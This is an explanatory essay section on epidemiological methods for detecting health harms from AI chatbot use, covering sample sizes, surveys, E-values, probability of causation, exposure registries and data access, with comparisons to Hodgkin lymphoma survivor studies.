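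Some effects are so small that detecting them takes many participants, even with perfect records. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 people in each group at the end of the study. If only 37% complete it, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers have to enrol about 17,600 per group. If they keep 85%, as the ABCD Study did for its measure of depressive symptoms, they need to enrol about 7,600 per group.

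The early Hodgkin studies succeeded with far fewer people because the effect was so large. At the rate in the 1996 cohort, a group of 100 girls would have had a better than 80% chance of at least two breast cancers. At general-population rates, the chance would have been about 1 in 1,000.

### Does any national survey link AI use to health?

Parikh and colleagues write that "no existing nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes". Whether this is still true depends on what counts as nationally representative.

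One large survey had already linked daily AI use to depressive symptoms. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 20,847 people in all 50 states, collected in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least daily. Their odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms were 1.29 times those of less frequent users (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46), after adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors. Perlis and colleagues call their sample nationally representative and weighted it to match the US population. But participants had chosen to join online survey panels, and weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join and people who never do.

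Depressive symptoms were associated with personal use of AI, but not with use for work or school. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users on a 27-point symptom scale, compared with 1.08 points higher for people who used it once a day. These estimates don't provide evidence that symptoms rise with more frequent use, but they are too imprecise to rule it out. The survey asked about AI use and symptoms at the same time, so depression could have led to the AI use.

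The same team then tracked symptoms over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They used three earlier waves of the survey to imitate a randomized trial, weighting frequent and infrequent AI users to make them comparable at the start. Frequent users' depressive symptoms changed by 0.18 points less than infrequent users' (interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more). The researchers conclude that AI is unlikely to cause more depressive symptoms in most US adults. That conclusion is too strong, because only 3,109 of the 19,099 people surveyed at the start (16%) returned, and the three waves spanned less than seven months. The result is still evidence against a large average effect over that period, if the people who returned were similar to those who didn't.

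Other surveys come close but don't settle the question. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction* used a random sample of 1,800 adults, but only in Hong Kong, and life satisfaction is not a health outcome in the usual sense. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) surveyed young Americans on how often they sought such advice and whether it helped, which measures their opinion of the advice rather than its effect on their health.

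A US government survey should soon fill part of the gap. The 2026 questionnaire for the National Cancer Institute's *Health Information National Trends Survey* includes questions on how often people use AI tools to find health information, and on low mood, worry and feeling isolated. The institute chose addresses at random and then one adult at each. The fieldwork dates are January to April 2026 (*What Is HINTS?*, 2026), and the data release is planned for early 2027 (*Survey Materials & Methods Reports*).

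So the statement by Parikh and colleagues still seems to hold for published US surveys that used random samples, but probably not for much longer. The new data will cover AI use only for health information, which people may look for because they already feel unwell. The survey also uses a new sample each round, so it can't follow people over time. Its previous round had 7,278 participants, about half as many as researchers would need to detect a rise from 20% to 22%, even with equal numbers of AI users and non-users.

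### How much confounding would explain the result?

Researchers can't adjust for a factor they didn't measure, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to account for the whole result:

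E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

For a relative risk of 1.1, such as a rise from 20% to 22%, the E-value is 1.43. This means a confounder could produce the entire result if it were at least 1.43 times as common among users as among other people and multiplied the risk by at least 1.43. A confounder that affects few people would have to be stronger. Suppose 30% of heavy chatbot users and 15% of other people have recently gone through a break-up, and a break-up multiplies the risk of depression by 1.8. Heavy users would then have 1.24 times the baseline risk and other people 1.12 times, so the relative risk would be about 1.1 even if the chatbot had no effect.

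In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, more than a quarter of participants had at least moderate depressive symptoms, and an odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when an outcome is that common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio if the outcome affects at least 15% of people. The square root of the survey's odds ratio of 1.29 is 1.14, which gives an E-value of about 1.5. An earlier psychiatric diagnosis, which the researchers did not account for, could easily be that strong a confounder. In another survey, young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice.

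The SIR of 75 in the 1996 Hodgkin cohort gives an E-value of about 150, and no ordinary difference in diet, income or family history comes near that. Hodgkin lymphoma itself is associated strongly enough with being in the cohort, since every member had had it and it is far more than 150 times as common there as in the general population. But to explain the breast cancers, the disease or a gene behind it would also have to raise the risk at least 75-fold. Comparisons between patients rule out more than the E-value does. Women who were over 30 when they had radiotherapy for the same disease had no excess of breast cancer, and among younger patients the risk rose with the dose to the breast.

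The feed studies fall between these extremes. The relative risk of 1.29 in Melbourne has an E-value of 1.9, and the 2.14 for suicidal behaviour among American children with rising scores for compulsive social media use has an E-value of 3.7. Existing distress could explain even the larger result, because a child who is already distressed may be several times as likely both to use an app compulsively and to attempt suicide. E-values also don't account for biased questionnaires, participants who drop out, or an outcome that came before the exposure.

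### From an average to one person

The probability of causation is the chance that an exposure caused an exposed person's illness. The usual estimate is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, where *RR* is the relative risk. If the relative risk is 2, exposed people have two cases for every one they would have had without the exposure, so the estimate is 50%. It is 99% for a relative risk of 75 and 9% for a relative risk of 1.1.

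The formula works only if the relative risk is causal and applies to the person in question. The Stanford study of Hodgkin patients shows how the second condition can fail. Its overall SIR of 4.1 would give every patient with breast cancer a 76% probability that radiotherapy caused it. But the SIR was 136 for girls treated before age 15, which gives 99%, and 0.7 for women treated after 30, which gives no reason to attribute the cancer to radiation. The average was wrong for both groups, and researchers could correct it only because they knew each patient's age at treatment.

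Nobody yet knows which characteristics make a user vulnerable to harm from a chatbot. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 would become depressed without the chatbot. Ten of the 1,000 are vulnerable, and all ten become depressed with the chatbot, when only one would have without it. The chatbot has no effect on the other 990. There are now 109 cases, so the relative risk is 1.09, and the formula gives an 8% probability that the chatbot caused any given case. The true figure is 90% for the vulnerable users who became depressed and zero for everyone else. A company could therefore accurately tell a court that its product had almost no average effect, even when a vulnerable user was right that it had harmed her.

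The formula also assumes that the exposure never protects anyone. Suppose instead that a chatbot prevents depression in 50 of the 100 people who would have had it, and causes depression in 60 others. The total rises from 100 cases to 110, and the relative risk of 1.1 again gives a probability of 9%. Yet the chatbot caused 60 of the 110 cases, or 55%. This is a realistic concern for a product that comforts some people and isolates others.

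A third problem is that radiation can bring forward a cancer that would have occurred anyway. If radiation gives a woman breast cancer at 45 instead of 70, a study that follows everyone to 75 counts one case with or without the radiation, so her case adds nothing to the excess. The formula can therefore underestimate the probability of causation even when the relative risk is correct.

A weak average effect is thus poor evidence for or against harm to any one user. Evidence about that person has to come from elsewhere, such as dated messages, earlier medical records, and whether the symptoms eased when the person stopped using the chatbot. The reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* provide some of this evidence. The questionnaire for people reporting on someone else included a question about how that person's behaviour or emotions changed after connecting with the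 AI. The answers can describe the order of events, but not how the person would have fared without the chatbot.

### Results that arrive after the product has gone

One objection to long studies of AI is that companies will replace the product before the results arrive. Parikh and colleagues note that even the most rigorous existing studies tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

The survivor studies also described treatments that doctors had largely stopped using, but doctors still used the findings to guide breast screening for women who had received those treatments and to lower radiation doses for later patients. Researchers published findings while the studies were still running, so no one had to wait for the final results.

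Late findings help people who were already exposed only if something can still be done for them, which depends on the harm. Hospitals could invite colonoscopy patients back if the doctor who examined them had a falling detection rate. The Dutch government could compensate families years later, though money could not give children back the years they had spent away from home. There is no equivalent of a mammogram for someone whose friendships faded during ten years of talking to a chatbot.

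Late findings help future users only if the new product works like the old one. A gray is the same amount of radiation now as it was in 1975, so researchers can use a dose-response line from old treatments to estimate the risk of a smaller dose today. They can also convert doses of many chemotherapy drugs to a common scale. No such scale exists for comparing an hour with one chatbot to an hour with its successor.

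Researchers could partly get around this by studying features that outlast a particular model, such as flattery, memory of past conversations, or messages that discourage users from leaving. A finding that flattery harms lonely teenagers would still be useful after a company withdrew the model studied, while a finding about "ChatGPT use in 2026" might not be.

### Problems that better records could solve

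Missing version histories are the easiest problem to fix. A company could keep a log for each account showing which model and safety settings the person used, when, and for how long. Researchers could then divide each user's person-years between versions. The log would not need to contain messages, but it would not show how a chatbot had adapted to that person, so some studies would still need the conversations.

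Researchers also need a list of users. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know how many people interact with an AI system or how many decisions it makes. Parikh and colleagues propose AI exposure registries, modelled on the networks that monitor the safety of medicines. Those networks are only a partial model because they rely heavily on reports from people who already suspect a drug. An AI registry would have to list users before anyone knew who would be harmed, so that it included people who stayed well, as the survivor studies do. Users would give permission for the registry to be linked to their hospital and death records.

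If such a registry relied on volunteers, it would probably over-represent enthusiasts and people with grievances. A company could instead invite a random sample of new account holders and record how many refused, as the Childhood Cancer Survivor Study did.

Access to the data is a harder problem because it involves both companies and users. Parikh and colleagues contrast AI, where companies control the data needed to study their own products, with medicines and pollution, where governments require reporting that gives researchers independent access. They therefore want compulsory data-sharing, independent audits and forms of access that protect privacy.

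Users have reason to be careful. In the KFF poll, 77% of Americans were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, but 41% of those who had used AI for their health had uploaded such information. People who share it with a chatbot may not want a university to read it. Only 22% of the Character.AI users in the Stanford survey donated their chats.

The ABCD Study shows how controlled access to data can work and how it can go wrong. The study's *ABCD Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026) explains that the data are in a secure system run for the US National Institutes of Health, and that researchers must sign an agreement and complete training before using them. But in 2026 the study acknowledged that fringe researchers had gained unauthorised access to government-supported data and used them to promote racist pseudoscience. According to the study's *What happened that led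 to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, applicants must now belong to an approved institution and have no record of misuse. The study has never released names or other identifying information.

A questionnaire score reveals little once researchers remove the name, but a year of chatbot messages about a marriage, a boss and an illness could still identify someone. It would be safer to let approved researchers analyze the conversations inside a secure facility and take away only the totals.

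Finally, researchers could enrol people when a product is released, before they first use it. They would then know who was lonely beforehand and could count users who gave up in the first week. Parikh and colleagues sketch a 12-month study of this kind, which would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use with questionnaires and phone logs. Twelve months is too short to detect slow harms, but researchers could keep following the same participants. If a company also chose at random which accounts received a new feature first, the two groups would be comparable until everyone had it. To detect a difference that takes five years to appear, the company would have to withhold the feature from one group for five years, which few companies would accept.

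### Problems that would remain

When nearly every teenager in a country has a ranked feed, better records can't create an unexposed group. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, much as they compare survivors who had different doses of radiation. This works if the harm increases with use, but it fails if a small amount of use causes most of the harm, because light users would then have nearly the same risk as heavy users and the study would find little difference.

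Comparing countries could help a little. Parikh and colleagues suggest using differences in regulation, such as China's rule that people must be able to opt out of recommendation systems. But countries also differ in schools, family life and how willing people are to admit to depression. Even with a million participants, a study of two countries provides only one comparison between sets of rules.

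The survivor method is even less able to detect harms to society as a whole, because they affect the comparison group too. If AI-written material lowered everyone's trust in all news, including that of people who never read such material, comparing users with non-users would not reveal the decline. The Dutch scandal may have had a similar effect. If it made families throughout the country afraid to claim benefits they were entitled to, the matched families would have been afraid too, and even a complete record of the model's selections would not have revealed the harm.

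Researchers can detect some shared effects by assigning whole schools or towns to different conditions, because friends then mostly have the same exposure. This could show whether classmates become lonelier when half a class uses companion chatbots. It would not work for a change in national politics or in how a whole generation forms relationships, because there is no second copy of the country to compare against.
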